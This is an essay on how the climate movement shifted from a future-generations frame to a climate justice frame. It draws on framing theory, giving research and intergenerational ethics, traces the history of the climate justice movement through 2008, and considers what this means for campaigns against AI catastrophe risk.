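# From Future Generations to Climate Justice: How the Climate Movement Changed Its Framing, and What It Suggests for AI Catastrophe Risk

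## Injustice frames: victims, culprits and why some messages move people

For decades, many climate advocates asked for action on behalf of people not yet born. From about 2000, and widely after the 2009 United Nations climate summit in Copenhagen, much of the movement focused instead on people already harmed by warming and on the companies and rich countries it held responsible. How complete that change was and whether it helped are open questions. They also matter to campaigners against AI catastrophe risk (the risk that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control), who likewise ask the public to act against a future harm and could attempt a similar change.

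The future-generations frame bases the case for climate action on a duty to people who will live later. An advocate using it to write about coastal flooding might say, "If we keep burning coal and oil, our grandchildren will inherit a coast that floods every year." The climate justice frame treats climate action as a remedy for unequal harm to people now alive, caused mainly by richer states and companies. An advocate using this frame might say, "Floods are already driving families in the Ganges delta from their homes, and the oil companies that profited should pay for the damage."

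Both sentences are about the same water. In the one about grandchildren, the victims do not exist yet, "we" are at fault, and the remedy is restraint. In the one about the delta, the victims already live in a particular place, somebody else is at fault, and the remedy is payment.

A message can have a culprit but no present victim, as in "Oil companies are robbing our grandchildren of their coast." It can also have present victims but no culprit, as in "Floods hit the poor first, so all of us must cut our emissions." Some activists do talk in this second way. *How does Extinction Rebellion engage with climate justice?* (2021) draws on ten interviews with members of the British protest group's Norwich branch. Most of them cared about the global South, yet they traced warming chiefly to greed, consumerism and a lack of awareness. Half thought it counter-productive to blame elites. Whether the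 movement began to talk about present victims and whether it began to blame someone are therefore separate questions that need separate evidence.

### Diagnosis, remedy and motive

A frame is a way of presenting an issue, including what is wrong, who is responsible and what to do about it. The idea comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who in 1974 described the mental schemes people use to make sense of events. In *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, Benford and Snow (2000) reviewed later research on how protest movements use frames. They argued, as they first had in 1988, that activists building a frame have three tasks: to diagnose a problem, including who or what is to blame; to propose a remedy, or at least a strategy; and to motivate people to join in, since many who accept the diagnosis and remedy still don't act.

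Diagnosing a problem includes assigning blame, which can cause trouble for a movement. American peace groups in the 1980s agreed that nuclear war was the danger but quarrelled bitterly over its cause, variously blaming moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, and one or both superpowers. The choice matters because it tends to narrow the remedies that look reasonable. For example, a group that blames the defence industry will struggle to explain why its main demand is a treaty.

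The motive for acting can also discourage action. Benford found that the same disarmament activists gave four kinds of reason to act: the threat is severe, it is urgent, action can work, and action is a duty. The more they stressed severity and urgency, the less they felt they could make a difference. They compensated by appealing to duty. Anyone who campaigns against a catastrophe should expect the same problem.

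### Injustice needs somebody to blame

Gamson's *Talking Politics* (1992), a study of how working people discuss public issues, divides the frames that support collective action into a different set of parts: injustice, agency and identity. Injustice means moral indignation, a judgment "laden with emotion" and not just a detached view that some distribution is unfair. Agency is the belief that "we" can change the situation. Identity is the sense of who "we" are, usually against a "they" with other interests or values.

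An injustice frame presents harm as a wrong that a culprit has done to a victim, and so as a reason for anger and action. In Gamson's account, indignation requires "motivated human actors who carry some of the onus" for the suffering. Without an adversary, the target of a campaign is likely to stay an abstraction, such as hunger, disease, poverty or war. People who regard a flood as bad weather respond with pity and practical help, but they can become angry once they believe that a company knew what its product would do and sold it anyway.

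There is decent evidence that Gamson's three components are associated with action. Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears pooled data from 182 studies of movements around the world in *Toward an integrative social identity model of collective action*. People were more likely to take an interest in a cause and act on it when they saw their own group suffering an injustice, identified strongly with that group, and felt that acting would achieve something. This describes a family in the Ganges delta, but not a sympathiser in Oslo or Chicago, unless the frame defines the group broadly enough to include both. The finding therefore gives less support than it first seems to for a justice frame aimed at comfortable audiences.

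Gamson argued that all collective action frames are injustice frames. Benford and Snow found little theoretical or empirical support for this, since many religious, self-help and identity movements seem to do without them. But injustice frames are nearly universal among movements that seek political or economic change, as climate and AI campaigners do. Even when people blame a particular adversary, they may direct their anger elsewhere. In a survey Benford and Snow describe, Dutch farmers blamed the European Union for their troubles but directed their anger at the Dutch government or at politics in general.

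### What makes a frame resonate

Frame resonance is how well a frame fits what its audience already believes, has experienced and finds credible. Benford and Snow divide it into credibility and salience.

Credibility depends partly on whether activists' conduct matches their claims, whether they can point to evidence in the world, and who is speaking. Because the speaker matters, peace groups gave platforms to a retired admiral and to Daniel Ellsberg, a former defence insider.

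A frame's salience depends on how central its values are to the audience's lives, how closely it matches their everyday experience, and how well it fits their culture's existing stories. Feminist appeals in the Czech Republic in the 1990s conflicted with many women's experience. The communist state had imposed paid work on women in the name of equality while leaving them with the housework, and many of them no longer wanted equality as a goal.

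A frame's resonance therefore depends on the audience and the time, which complicates any before-and-after comparison of climate framing. As damage from warming accumulates, a frame about present victims gains evidence and comes closer to people's experience, even if activists don't change their wording. Some of the justice frame's appeal may come from this damage rather than from the framing. Advocates warning of a catastrophe that has not started do not have that advantage.

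### The identifiable victim effect

Advocates often defend the shift in focus to present-day victims by citing the identifiable victim effect, a finding from psychology. People tend to give more help to a particular, nameable person who has suffered harm than to victims described only by a statistic or to possible future people.

The best-known demonstration is *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006). The researchers paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university five dollars each to fill in an unrelated survey, then handed them a letter inviting them to give some of it to the charity Save the Children. Some letters contained facts about hunger in Africa, and others had a photograph and short description of one little girl. Among participants who read only the letter, those given the statistics donated $1.17 on average and those shown the girl donated $2.83. The other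 half had first read a short lesson about this effect, and they donated $1.36 for the girl and $1.26 for the statistical victims. The lesson reduced donations for the girl but did little to raise donations for the statistical victims.

An earlier experiment that Small and colleagues describe bears more directly on future people. The housing charity Habitat for Humanity asked people for money to build a house for a needy family. Some were told that the family "has been selected" and others that it "will be selected", but none were told who the family was. Gifts were still significantly larger when the family had already been chosen. If that result is sound, future victims attract less help both because there are no photographs of them and because nothing has yet settled who they will be.

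The identifiable victim effect has not replicated well. The replication atlas entry for the Pennsylvania experiments, FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, lists one attempt to repeat them, by Maier and colleagues in 2024. It failed, with an estimated effect of zero to three decimal places. Most recently, a team at VU Amsterdam led by René Bekkers screened research on charitable giving for findings that replicate. *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) reports that the effect did not hold up in field experiments or in a registered report, which a journal accepts before anyone knows the result.

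The related belief that one victim moves people more than many do is no better supported. *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* repeated an earlier experiment with more than a thousand participants and found the reverse of the original result: people felt more compassion for a group of children than for a single child. Meier's *Compassion for all* looked at real appeals on the crowdfunding site GoFundMe and found that projects raised more money when they appeared to have more victims.

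Identifiable victims may still affect how people feel. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* found across several experiments that pictures and descriptions of a child stirred stronger emotions but did not make people more willing to donate. Identifiable culprits may matter as well. Small and Loewenstein found in 2005 that people felt angrier at an identifiable wrongdoer than at an unidentified one, and punished the identifiable one more harshly. This could be more useful for an injustice frame than the findings on victims, but it is one laboratory finding and should not carry much weight, since a related finding from the same research programme did not hold up.

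So the case for speaking of present victims has to rest on something other than the claim that showing a victim's face increases donations. Other grounds include anger at a wrong, the victims' own readiness to organise, and the rules of courts that hear only from people already affected. According to Lake, the findings that do replicate in research on giving are that people give more when somebody asks them directly, and when their gift is more likely to carry a campaign past its target, which looks much like Gamson's agency. Reminding people of their own moral values does not reliably make them give more.

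### A wrong that nobody has suffered yet

An injustice frame needs someone who has done wrong and someone who has suffered it. AI catastrophe risk has plausible wrongdoers, since a handful of identifiable companies build the most advanced systems, but nobody has suffered the catastrophe. Gamson's theory predicts that when a risk has no present victims, people will agree with the campaigners but few will join their protests.

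One objection to this is that exposing people to a grave danger without their consent already wrongs them, whether or not the danger comes to pass. On this view everyone alive is already a victim, though a group that includes everyone is a poor fit for the "we" against "they" that Gamson thought collective action needs. Another objection is that the disarmament movement built mass support around a nuclear war that had not happened, and the activists Benford studied kept going more out of duty than grievance. The comparison is imperfect, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki had left survivors who could describe what the weapons do. Still, it shows that the lack of a victim makes mobilizing people harder but perhaps not impossible.

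### Opinion, participation and policy

Whether a frame works depends on what it is supposed to change. It may change opinions (what people believe or say they support), participation (who joins, marches, donates or goes to jail) or policy (laws, court orders and budgets).

Researchers who study social movements have long distinguished between persuading people to agree with a cause, which they call consensus mobilization, and persuading them to act on it, which they call action mobilization. Benford and Snow describe the step from the first to the second as "moving people from the balcony to the barricades." Gamson lists several obstacles to that step. People may be fully convinced that things should change but doubt that they can. Protest can be risky or dull, and some people have a sick child or an ageing parent to care for. People also tend to join when their friends do. Even when people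 act, policy change also depends on elections, opponents and the timing of outside events.

Public opinion, participation and legislation can move in different directions. A frame that names an enemy might draw committed people to protests but put off the moderate voters a bill needs. Roger Hallam, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, raised a similar concern when he argued that the group would lose its popular appeal if it focused on the global South. The evidence for each outcome also differs. In a message test, researchers randomly assign people to read different messages, then compare their attitudes or actions. These tests mostly measure opinion in the minutes after reading, while crowd counts measure participation. Neither provides much evidence about legislation.

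### Reading success back into the frame

The main criticism of framing theory is that it explains victories after the fact. After a movement wins, a scholar concludes that its frame resonated and cites the victory as proof. Benford and Snow concede this about studies of contests between movements and their opponents, which they say shed little light on the outcome beyond "the tautology that those who won employed the most resonant framings." Studies of failed frames are rare, which makes the error harder to catch. Benford (1997) had already complained, more than two decades after Goffman's book, that systematic empirical studies were overdue.

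A frame may also prevail for reasons unrelated to resonance, so someone who looks only at a movement's frame and its victories may wrongly credit the wording. Valocchi's historical work, cited by Benford and Snow, found that the American civil rights movement settled on a "rights" frame because of who controlled the funding, whom political elites listened to, and which rival organisations the authorities repressed.

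Resonance can be assessed separately from success. Researchers can judge a frame's credibility and closeness to experience before the outcome is known, then compare groups that won with groups that lost. Cress and Snow came nearest to this in their 2000 study of 15 organisations of homeless people in eight American cities. They looked at organisation, tactics, political conditions and framing together, and found six combinations that led to gains. A well-developed diagnosis or remedy recurred most often across the six, and no other condition appeared in more than three. Benford and Snow say that a single study of this kind is hardly conclusive. Cress and Snow's study also concerns people demanding help with an injury they were living through, so it cannot show what a good frame would do for a movement whose victims have yet to appear.

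## Future generations as the people to be protected

An appeal belongs to the future-generations frame only if it gives the interests of future people as the reason to act now, whether those people are the speaker's own descendants or strangers. A forecast of higher seas in 2100, for example, qualifies only if the speaker argues for cutting emissions now to protect the people who will live beside those seas.

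### Brundtland, Rio and Hansen

The best-known statement of the frame is the World Commission on Environment and Development's *Our Common Future* (1987), usually called the Brundtland report after the commission's chair, Norwegian prime minister Gro Harlem Brundtland. It defined sustainable development as development that meets present needs without leaving future generations unable to meet theirs. The commissioners wrote that "we borrow environmental capital from future generations" with no plan to pay it back. They added that most decision makers of the day would be dead before the heavier effects of global warming arrived, while most young voters would still be alive.

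At Rio de Janeiro in 1992, governments agreed in Article 3.1 of the *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (UNFCCC) to protect the climate "for the benefit of present and future generations of humankind". In the same sentence, they based this duty on equity and on countries' "common but differentiated responsibilities", and in the next they agreed that developed countries should take the lead.

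James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, made the appeal personal. After testifying to Congress in the late 1980s, he kept a low profile for 15 years. Talbott's *'Grandfather of global warming' won't keep quiet* reports that he returned to public argument after his first grandchild was born, because he did not want his grandchildren to say that "opa understood what was happening" but had not made it clear. The title of Hansen's *Storms of My Grandchildren* (2009) refers to the violent storms he expected once the ice sheets began to break up. He told readers to be "a protector of your children and grandchildren".

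All three texts also contain material that a climate justice campaigner could use. The Brundtland commissioners called the inequality between rich and poor countries the planet's main environmental problem. Governments noted in the preamble of the UNFCCC that developed countries had produced the largest share of past and current emissions. Hansen blamed special interests and money in politics, accused governments of greenwash, and recommended the campaign group 350.org for its leadership in the struggle for "climate justice". Blame and inequality were discussed from the start, so any later shift must have been one of emphasis.

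### Grandchildren and strangers

In December 2008 Hansen wrote to Barack and Michelle Obama on behalf of "fellow parents" worried about the planet that would pass to "our children, grandchildren, and those yet to be born". That phrase combines two quite different duties, one to our children and grandchildren and one to the generations after them. *What Kind of Environment Do We Owe Future Generations?* (Buchanan, 2011) finds that American politicians routinely do the same, often saying "children and grandchildren" when they mean all future generations. It cites a 2009 Senate hearing at which a senator and a company executive used the terms interchangeably.

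A duty to one's own descendants is based on love. It extends to about the end of this century and covers descendants one has met or can imagine meeting, but it leaves out other people's grandchildren. A rich grandfather could fulfill this duty by leaving his family money and a house on high ground, without cutting any emissions.

A duty to strangers centuries away has to rest on justice or common humanity. It covers everyone, and people cannot fulfil it by leaving an inheritance to their own descendants. Few people feel this duty strongly. Buchanan doubts that people would decide the same way for a great-great-great-great-grandchild as for their own child.

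One argument bases justice toward future generations on parents' love for their children. Each generation cares about its children and teaches them to care about theirs, so concern passes on indefinitely. Buchanan finds this clever but thinks that people may care less as the connection becomes more indirect, and that uncertainty about the far future makes it easy to excuse long-term losses. I think he is right to doubt it, and that advocates who talk about grandchildren in order to protect the people of 2400 are relying on a feeling that may not extend that far.

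### What advocates liked about it

Speakers who use this frame do not have to accuse anyone. Hansen could write to a president as one parent to another. Avoiding accusation is also useful in negotiations. The Brundtland commission had 22 members from 21 countries, and *The Brundtland Commission* (2013) describes reconciling members from the rich North and the poor South as the commission's biggest challenge. They still produced a unanimous report. Ministers from either side can sign a sentence that says "We borrow", which probably helped, though there is no way to test this.

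Advocates also hope that the appeal crosses party lines. Buchanan observes that each side invokes children and grandchildren in virtually every American policy debate. The language is therefore respectable in both parties, but it does little to settle debates between them. Opponents of environmental rules, for example, can argue that the cost will leave the same grandchildren poorer. Message tests can show whether legacy messages change anyone's mind.

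The best argument for the frame comes from physics. Much of the carbon dioxide emitted today will stay in the air for centuries, and the oceans warm slowly, so a large part of the damage arrives after the people who caused it have died. Talbott reports Hansen's estimate that about as much warming was still "in the pipeline" as had already occurred. In his book, Hansen warned that this inertia "is not a true friend", because it hides the danger early on and later makes the change harder to reverse. This argument does not depend on the audience, and it still holds now that many people are suffering from warming.

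### Claimants who cannot speak, vote or sue

The Brundtland commissioners saw the main political weakness themselves: "future generations do not vote; they have no political or financial power". Future people also cannot organise to gain power, as living groups sometimes can, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes the imbalance of power between them and the living as permanent. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner calls one result the "tyranny of the contemporary", in which each generation takes modest benefits for itself and leaves severe, accumulating burdens to all its successors.

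Philosophers disagree about whether people not yet born can have rights against us. On the will theory of rights, a person holds a right only if she can exercise it, by demanding or waiving what someone owes her. Someone born in 2200 cannot exercise a right against anyone alive today. On the interest theory, she can hold a right if it protects her interests, and she plainly has an interest in a tolerable climate.

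International law has not settled the matter either. In an advisory opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice described present generations as "trustees of humanity". But Lawrence (2026), in *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Future Generations*, explains that the court treated fairness between generations only as a guide to interpreting other rules. States must give "due regard" to future people's interests when they carry out their existing obligations. The UN General Assembly had explicitly asked about future generations, but only the court's vice-president, Julia Sebutinde, addressed whether states owe them obligations. Lawrence worries that a government could comply by saying it had considered future people, without changing anything. Claims under national constitutions have sometimes gone further.

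Future people cannot speak, so others speak for them and have to guess what they would want. The young are a partial exception. They were the harshest critics at the Brundtland commission's hearings, and three decades later school strikers spoke as living members of the generation at risk.

The other political weakness is that the "we" who borrow from the future include both an oil executive and a subsistence farmer. Almost everyone alive adds some emissions, and everyone inherited an economy that earlier people built on coal and oil, so everyone is only partly to blame. Without Gamson's "they", such a message is more likely to produce guilt or a sense of duty than indignation.

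### Discounting the distant future

Parfit (1981), in *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate*, criticised the practice of giving costs and benefits less weight the further in the future they fall. Most economists discount in this way when they judge large public projects. With a yearly discount rate *r*, damage *D* that occurs *t* years from now has a present value of *D* / (1 + *r*)^*t*.

At a discount rate of 3%, a million dollars of damage in 100 years counts as about $52,000 today. In 200 years it counts as about $2,700, and in 500 years as 38 cents, so an official who applied that rate would refuse to spend a dollar now to prevent it. At 1%, the damage in 500 years would count as about $6,900. For the distant future, the choice of rate can matter more than the estimate of the damage.

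Some reasons for discounting are easier to defend than others. If future people will be richer, an extra dollar will do less for them than for a poor person today. Distant effects are also less certain. Neither reason supports the "pure" time discount that economists apply to well-being itself, which assumes that a person's suffering matters less because it happens later. Mogensen's *The only ethical argument for positive delta* examines whether weakening family ties could justify such a discount. On average, a person passes half of their genes to a child, a quarter to a grandchild and less than a thousandth to a descendant ten generations on. Advocates who base their case on grandchildren are therefore open to the objection that if kinship is the reason to care, concern should shrink as kinship does.

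### The non-identity problem

Philosophers have also asked whether climate policy can harm people in the distant future at all. Derek Parfit gave the best-known account of this puzzle. Suppose a government must choose between Cut, a rapid end to coal burning, and Delay, which keeps energy cheap for decades. It chooses Delay. In 2200 a woman called Amina lives in a hotter and poorer world. Her life is hard but worth living.

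1. The choice between Cut and Delay affects which jobs people take, where they live, whom they meet and when they conceive children.
2. Each person grows from one particular egg and one particular sperm. If a couple conceives a month later, they have a different child.
3. These differences spread over the generations, until almost nobody born under Delay would also have been born under Cut.
4. So if the government had chosen Cut, Amina would almost certainly never have existed.
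5. An act harms a person only if it makes her worse off than she would otherwise have been.
6. Since Amina's life is worth living, Delay has not made her worse off, and so has not harmed her. The same is true of nearly everyone else alive in 2200.
7. An act is wrong only if it is bad for somebody. If Delay was also good for the people who lived before Amina, it was not wrong.

The early steps are more plausible than they look. The European Commission has estimated that Erasmus, its student exchange programme, may have led to more than a million births, and rebuilding a country's energy system would affect far more lives than a year abroad. Philosophers disagree about the size of the effect. *Climate change, intergenerational justice, and the non-identity effect* rejects one claim that the effect is insignificant for climate policy and argues that it depends on which policies one compares.

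Most philosophers, including Parfit, reject the conclusion, so they have to reject one of the premises. A standard reply replaces step 5 with a threshold notion of harm. On this view, an act can harm a person by causing her to live below a minimum that everyone is due, even if she would not otherwise have existed. Amina can therefore complain that she is worse off than she ought to be, even though Cut would not have benefited her.

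The reply has two drawbacks. Someone has to decide where the threshold lies, and people above it have no complaint of this kind. Buchanan notes that even under pessimistic projections, future generations will be much richer in material terms than people today. A wealthy person in 2200 who has never seen a living coral reef might then have no claim, unless the threshold includes a healthy environment as well as an income.

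Other philosophers reject step 7 instead. They hold that one future can be worse than another even if it is worse for nobody in particular. On this view there is still a duty to cut emissions but no victim, and an injustice frame needs one. The threshold reply is therefore more useful to campaigners.

Few voters have heard of the non-identity problem, and it probably doesn't reduce support for the movement. But it can matter in court. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes "wrongful life" suits, in which a child born with a serious disorder sues over medical negligence, even though the child would never have been born without it. Most courts have felt forced to reject such claims.

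The puzzle does not apply to children already born, who exist whichever policy a government now chooses, but it does apply to part of the climate justice frame. Parfit asked how many of us could claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars. A flood victim in Bangladesh faces the same argument as Amina if she seeks compensation for British coal smoke from 1850, but not if she seeks it for emissions since her own birth.

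### The people already being harmed

Justice campaigners made a different complaint, that talk of future generations drew attention away from people whom warming was already hurting. The international lawyer Stephen Humphreys makes a version of it in *Against future generations* (2022). He argues that the appeal blurs important boundaries and "abjures concrete urgent existing responsibilities towards those alive today" while appearing to accept responsibility for an abstract future. If the harm is always in the future, nobody has to pay for it yet. Describing the debt as one that "our generation" owes the next also obscures what rich countries may owe poor ones.

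The complaint fits some of the texts better than others. The Brundtland commissioners wrote at length about victims in their own time, including perhaps a million people killed by drought and its effects in Africa while the commission worked. They attributed these deaths to poverty, debt and bad policy, and expected serious damage from warming only in the next century. It would be unfair to accuse them of hiding climate victims whom almost nobody could yet identify. The complaint fits Hansen better. As late as 2009 he wrote that the effects of climate change had so far "been limited", and he expected the great storms to come in his grandchildren's lifetimes, when campaigners from poor countries were already describing losses they had suffered by the time he wrote.

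Wewerinke-Singh, Garg and Agarwalla replied to Humphreys in *In Defence of Future Generations* (2023). They point out that concern for later generations also has roots in Indigenous law, and they want frontline communities, which suffer climate damage first or worst, to help shape how lawyers use the idea. Their case is supported by the request that Vanuatu, a Pacific island state, made to the International Court of Justice to recognise duties towards future generations, which Lawrence describes. He also suggests that the judges may have avoided the subject for fear of seeming to favour developed countries over developing ones, so Humphreys's worry may have had some influence even though a threatened country had asked the court to recognise these duties.

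The two groups of victims also overlap. African Law Matters' *Future African Generations and Intergenerational Climate Justice* cites a UN estimate that 10.9 billion people will be born this century, compared with 7.7 billion then alive, most of them in the global South, particularly Africa. Many of the future people advocates want to protect will be the children and grandchildren of people already being harmed by warming. Rapid emission cuts help both groups. Their interests conflict more when a government with a limited budget must choose between a sea wall that a delta needs this decade and research that might lower emissions after 2060.

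## From environmental justice to a climate justice network, 1982 to 2009

In the 1980s, Black Americans involved in disputes over toxic waste developed much of the language that campaigners later used to talk about people already suffering from warming. Activists began applying it to the climate in the 1990s.

### Toxic waste and race

In 1978 a contractor secretly dumped oil containing PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, along about 240 miles of North Carolina roadside. The state decided to bury the contaminated soil in Warren County, which was poor and mostly Black. When the first trucks arrived in September 1982, residents and civil rights activists lay down in the road. The police arrested more than 500 people over about six weeks, and the state still filled the landfill.

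The protesters feared for the residents' drinking water. They blamed the state government, which they believed had chosen the county because its people had little power to refuse. The landfill was still empty when the protests began, so it had not yet made anybody ill. Environmental justice, the movement against the concentration of pollution in poor and non-white communities, thus formed around a risk. But the risk fell on particular people, who could see that richer and whiter counties did not face it.

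In 1987 the United Church of Christ's Commission for Racial Justice published *Toxic Wastes and Race in the United States*. Its researchers compared areas that had commercial hazardous waste facilities with areas that did not, and found that race predicted the location of a facility better than income did. In areas with one facility, the average minority share of the population was about twice as high as in areas with none. The commission named Black, Hispanic and other minority communities as the people harmed, and blamed both industry and government. The correlation couldn't show whether companies put waste near minority residents or those residents moved to places where waste had made housing cheap, and researchers argued over that for years. Still, the report gave campaigners evidence that one county's grievance was part of a national pattern.

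In October 1991 several hundred delegates met in Washington for the First National People of Color Environmental Leadership Summit and adopted seventeen Principles of Environmental Justice, none of which mentioned the climate. The delegates described people of colour as the victims of five centuries of colonization. They held polluting producers, governments and multinational corporations responsible, and demanded compensation for victims and an equal part in decisions.

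### "Greenhouse gangsters"

*Greenhouse Gangsters vs. Climate Justice*, published in San Francisco in November 1999, contains an early definition of climate justice. Bruno, Karliner and Brotsky wrote it for the Transnational Resource and Action Center, a campaign group that later became CorpWatch. They blamed five private oil companies by name: Exxon Mobil, BP Amoco, Shell, Chevron and Texaco.

Their list of victims started with people the oil industry harmed directly, such as villagers in the Niger Delta, Indigenous peoples in the Amazon, and the mostly poor, non-white neighbours of American refineries. Next came the victims of extreme weather, including the 1998 floods in Bangladesh and Hurricane Mitch, which hit Central America the same year. They connected the two groups by arguing that warming was the last stage in a chain of local injuries that began at the oil well. A refinery's neighbours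 and a flooded farmer in Bangladesh could then see themselves as victims of the same companies.

Many people blamed consumers. The paper called this "partly true", but argued that most Americans couldn't easily buy a solar-powered house or get to work by public transport. By its figures, oil from the five companies accounted for about 10% of the world's carbon emissions, or some 2,050 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, slightly more than the 1,970 million tonnes emitted by South America, Central America and Africa together.

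Most of those 2,050 million tonnes came out of customers' engines and boilers, so the comparison counts the same tonne against both Shell and the country where a driver burned the petrol. Whether the seller or the buyer is responsible for it is a moral question that the figures cannot settle. Bruno and colleagues were also selective about which companies they blamed. They reported that Saudi Arabia's state-owned Aramco was the largest single corporate source, with nearly 7% of global emissions, but they concentrated on the private companies, partly because three of these refined and sold most of Aramco's oil. A boycott or a shareholder campaign could also reach Exxon much more easily than the Saudi state.

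Bruno and colleagues still appealed to future generations. When they explained why they called the companies gangsters, they accused the companies of "effectively stealing our children's future".

An early ZNetwork notice of the report said environmentalists hoped the new term "climate justice" would resonate with grassroots activists as "environmental justice" had.

### The Hague, Bali and Durban

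In November 2000 CorpWatch and its allies held the first Climate Justice Summit in The Hague, where governments were negotiating the details of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for rich countries. The organisers brought in people who lived near oil wells and refineries, and blamed the oil industry and the governments they thought were giving in to it.

CorpWatch's *Bali Principles of Climate Justice* (2002) is the most detailed early statement of the frame. A coalition drafted it in Bali in June 2002, during preparations for the Johannesburg Earth Summit, and released it in Johannesburg that August. The thirteen endorsers included India's National Fishworkers Forum, the Indigenous Environmental Network, Third World Network, Friends of the Earth International and Greenpeace International.

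The coalition wrote that warming's effects were "already being felt around the world", most heavily by small island states, women, young people, coastal and Indigenous peoples, fisherfolk, the poor and the elderly. It blamed industrialized nations and transnational corporations above all, but also overconsumption by elites in poor countries. It accused development banks and Northern governments, particularly the United States, of compromising the UN's efforts. Its demands included full compensation for victims and strict liability for fossil-fuel companies, which would make them pay for past and current damage even if no one could prove negligence.

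The drafters openly modelled the 2002 principles on those of 1991. Both lists begin with the sacredness of Mother Earth and demand compensation for victims, but the 2002 list describes them as "victims of climate change and associated injustices". American activists also drew on the 1991 summit for the principles in the University of Michigan's *The Climate Justice Declaration*, whose endorsers included Tom Goldtooth of the Indigenous Environmental Network.

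The Bali coalition's principles were the first full programme for climate justice, and they also gave future people a stronger claim than their 1991 model had. The 1991 delegates had mentioned future generations only in connection with education and personal consumption. In their 27th and last principle, the Bali drafters declared that people not yet born have a right to a stable climate, a healthy planet and natural resources.

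Two years later activists and researchers met in Durban, South Africa, and signed a declaration against carbon trading, in which companies buy and sell permits to emit. They argued that governments were turning the atmosphere into private property and giving most of it to the largest polluters. They said the people harmed included those living beside projects that earned carbon credits, such as tree plantations and a Durban rubbish dump from which the World Bank planned to buy credits. They blamed governments, corporations and the World Bank, widening the target from those who caused warming to include those they believed were profiting from a false solution. Many mainstream environmental groups supported carbon markets, so the declaration put the signatories at odds with potential allies.

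### Four meanings of climate justice

By then activists were using "climate justice" for at least four different claims. Bruno and colleagues had already combined several of them on one page, and the Bali coalition endorsed all four.

| Climate justice between | Who has the claim | Against whom | A typical demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Poor countries and small islands | Industrialized countries | Payment of an "ecological debt" for past emissions |
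| Groups within a state | Poor and non-white communities, fossil-fuel workers | Their own government and richer fellow citizens | Climate policy that does not fall hardest on them |
| Generations | People not yet born | People alive now | A stable climate |
| Companies and the public | People harmed by extraction, refining or warming | Coal, oil and gas companies | Strict liability for the damage |

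Only the claim between generations depends on people who do not yet exist. The climate justice frame concerns harm to people now alive and covers the other three claims, though campaigners have often used "climate justice" for all four.

A policy can satisfy one claim and violate another. Suppose Britain paid for sea walls in Bangladesh with a tax on petrol. That would advance justice between states somewhat, but it would be unjust within Britain if the tax fell hardest on low-paid workers who drive to work. And if Bangladeshi officials built the walls around expensive property, poor Bangladeshis would be left unprotected.

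Scandrett's *Climate Justice* describes the Climate Justice Fund, which the Scottish government set up for development projects in poorer countries, mainly Malawi. Even some of the fund's supporters criticised the government for missing its own emission targets and continuing to back the fossil-fuel industry at home. Scandrett argues that treating climate justice purely as a matter between North and South suited the governing party, because it drew attention to foreign aid and away from domestic policies that ministers controlled.

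The claims of living people can also conflict with those of future generations. The Bali coalition demanded a halt to new fossil-fuel exploration, nuclear power stations and large hydroelectric dams. Communities that a reservoir would displace have good reason to oppose a dam, but someone born in 2150, who would benefit from the fastest possible end to coal, might well prefer it. The coalition affirmed both groups' rights without explaining how to choose between them.

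Aramco is a different kind of hard case because it is a company owned by a state that many people class as part of the global South. Making it pay would advance the public's claim against companies, but the money would come from a developing country's treasury.

### Who counts as the frontline

Environmental justice and climate justice differ in how close their spokespeople were to the harm. Scandrett traces environmental justice to the local struggles of people directly affected by pollution, and climate justice to the global justice movement, the loose alliance against corporate-led globalisation that disrupted the World Trade Organization's meeting in Seattle in 1999. Schlosberg and Collins (2014), in *From environmental to climate justice*, emphasise the continuity between the two. They reviewed the principles and demands of grassroots groups and found the concerns of environmental justice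 "clear and consistent": local impacts, unequal vulnerability and a community's right to speak and decide for itself. They distinguish this grassroots discourse from academic theories of justice and from the more pragmatic policies of elite environmental organisations.

The two accounts are compatible. The Bali text shows that climate campaigners took much of their wording from environmental justice, while many of the people and tactics came from the global justice movement. Hadden (2014), in *Explaining Variation in Transnational Climate Change Activism*, calls the spread of ideas, activists and tactics from one movement to another "spillover".

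The difference in origins mattered because people fighting a local polluter did not always see themselves as climate victims. Scandrett describes Scottish communities that opposed extracting gas from coal beds but explicitly rejected arguments about the climate. Planning and licensing rules encouraged them to focus on immediate local effects, and they worried that talking about warming would make them look opposed to the project from the start. At Mainshill, an opencast coal mine in South Lanarkshire, direct-action activists set up a camp to support local opponents. Some campers then dismantled a conveyor belt at another mine nearby. Local people complained that this put more coal lorries on their roads, and warned that they would leave the camp if it happened again.

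These are a few Scottish cases, and affected people did lead elsewhere, including the fishworkers and Indigenous groups behind the Bali principles. But counting every community near a mine or refinery as part of the climate justice movement would overestimate its size.

### The break with Climate Action Network

For most of this period, a different network, Climate Action Network (CAN), represented environmentalists at the UN talks. Founded in 1989, it included most of the large environmental organisations. According to *Climate change or what?* (Svensson and Wahlström, 2021), CAN based all its political demands on peer-reviewed science to stay credible against people who denied that the climate was changing. Its members lobbied delegates and gave technical advice. Disagreements over carbon markets, fairness between North and South, and disruptive protest surfaced during the Kyoto negotiations,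 but the critics had no rival organisation of comparable reach.

During the UN talks in Bali in December 2007, Friends of the Earth International, Carbon Trade Watch, ActionAid Asia and others formed a network called Climate Justice Now!, a name that was also the heading of the Durban declaration. The member list in its *CJN Principles* also includes the small farmers' movement La Via Campesina, Oilwatch, the Philippine Freedom from Debt Coalition and members of the Durban group. The network spoke for Indigenous peoples, small farmers and the poor of the global South, and called for Indigenous land rights and local control over energy, forests and water. It blamed rich countries, corporations and the economic system that connected them. In September 2008, advocates of radical direct action formed another network, Climate Justice Action.

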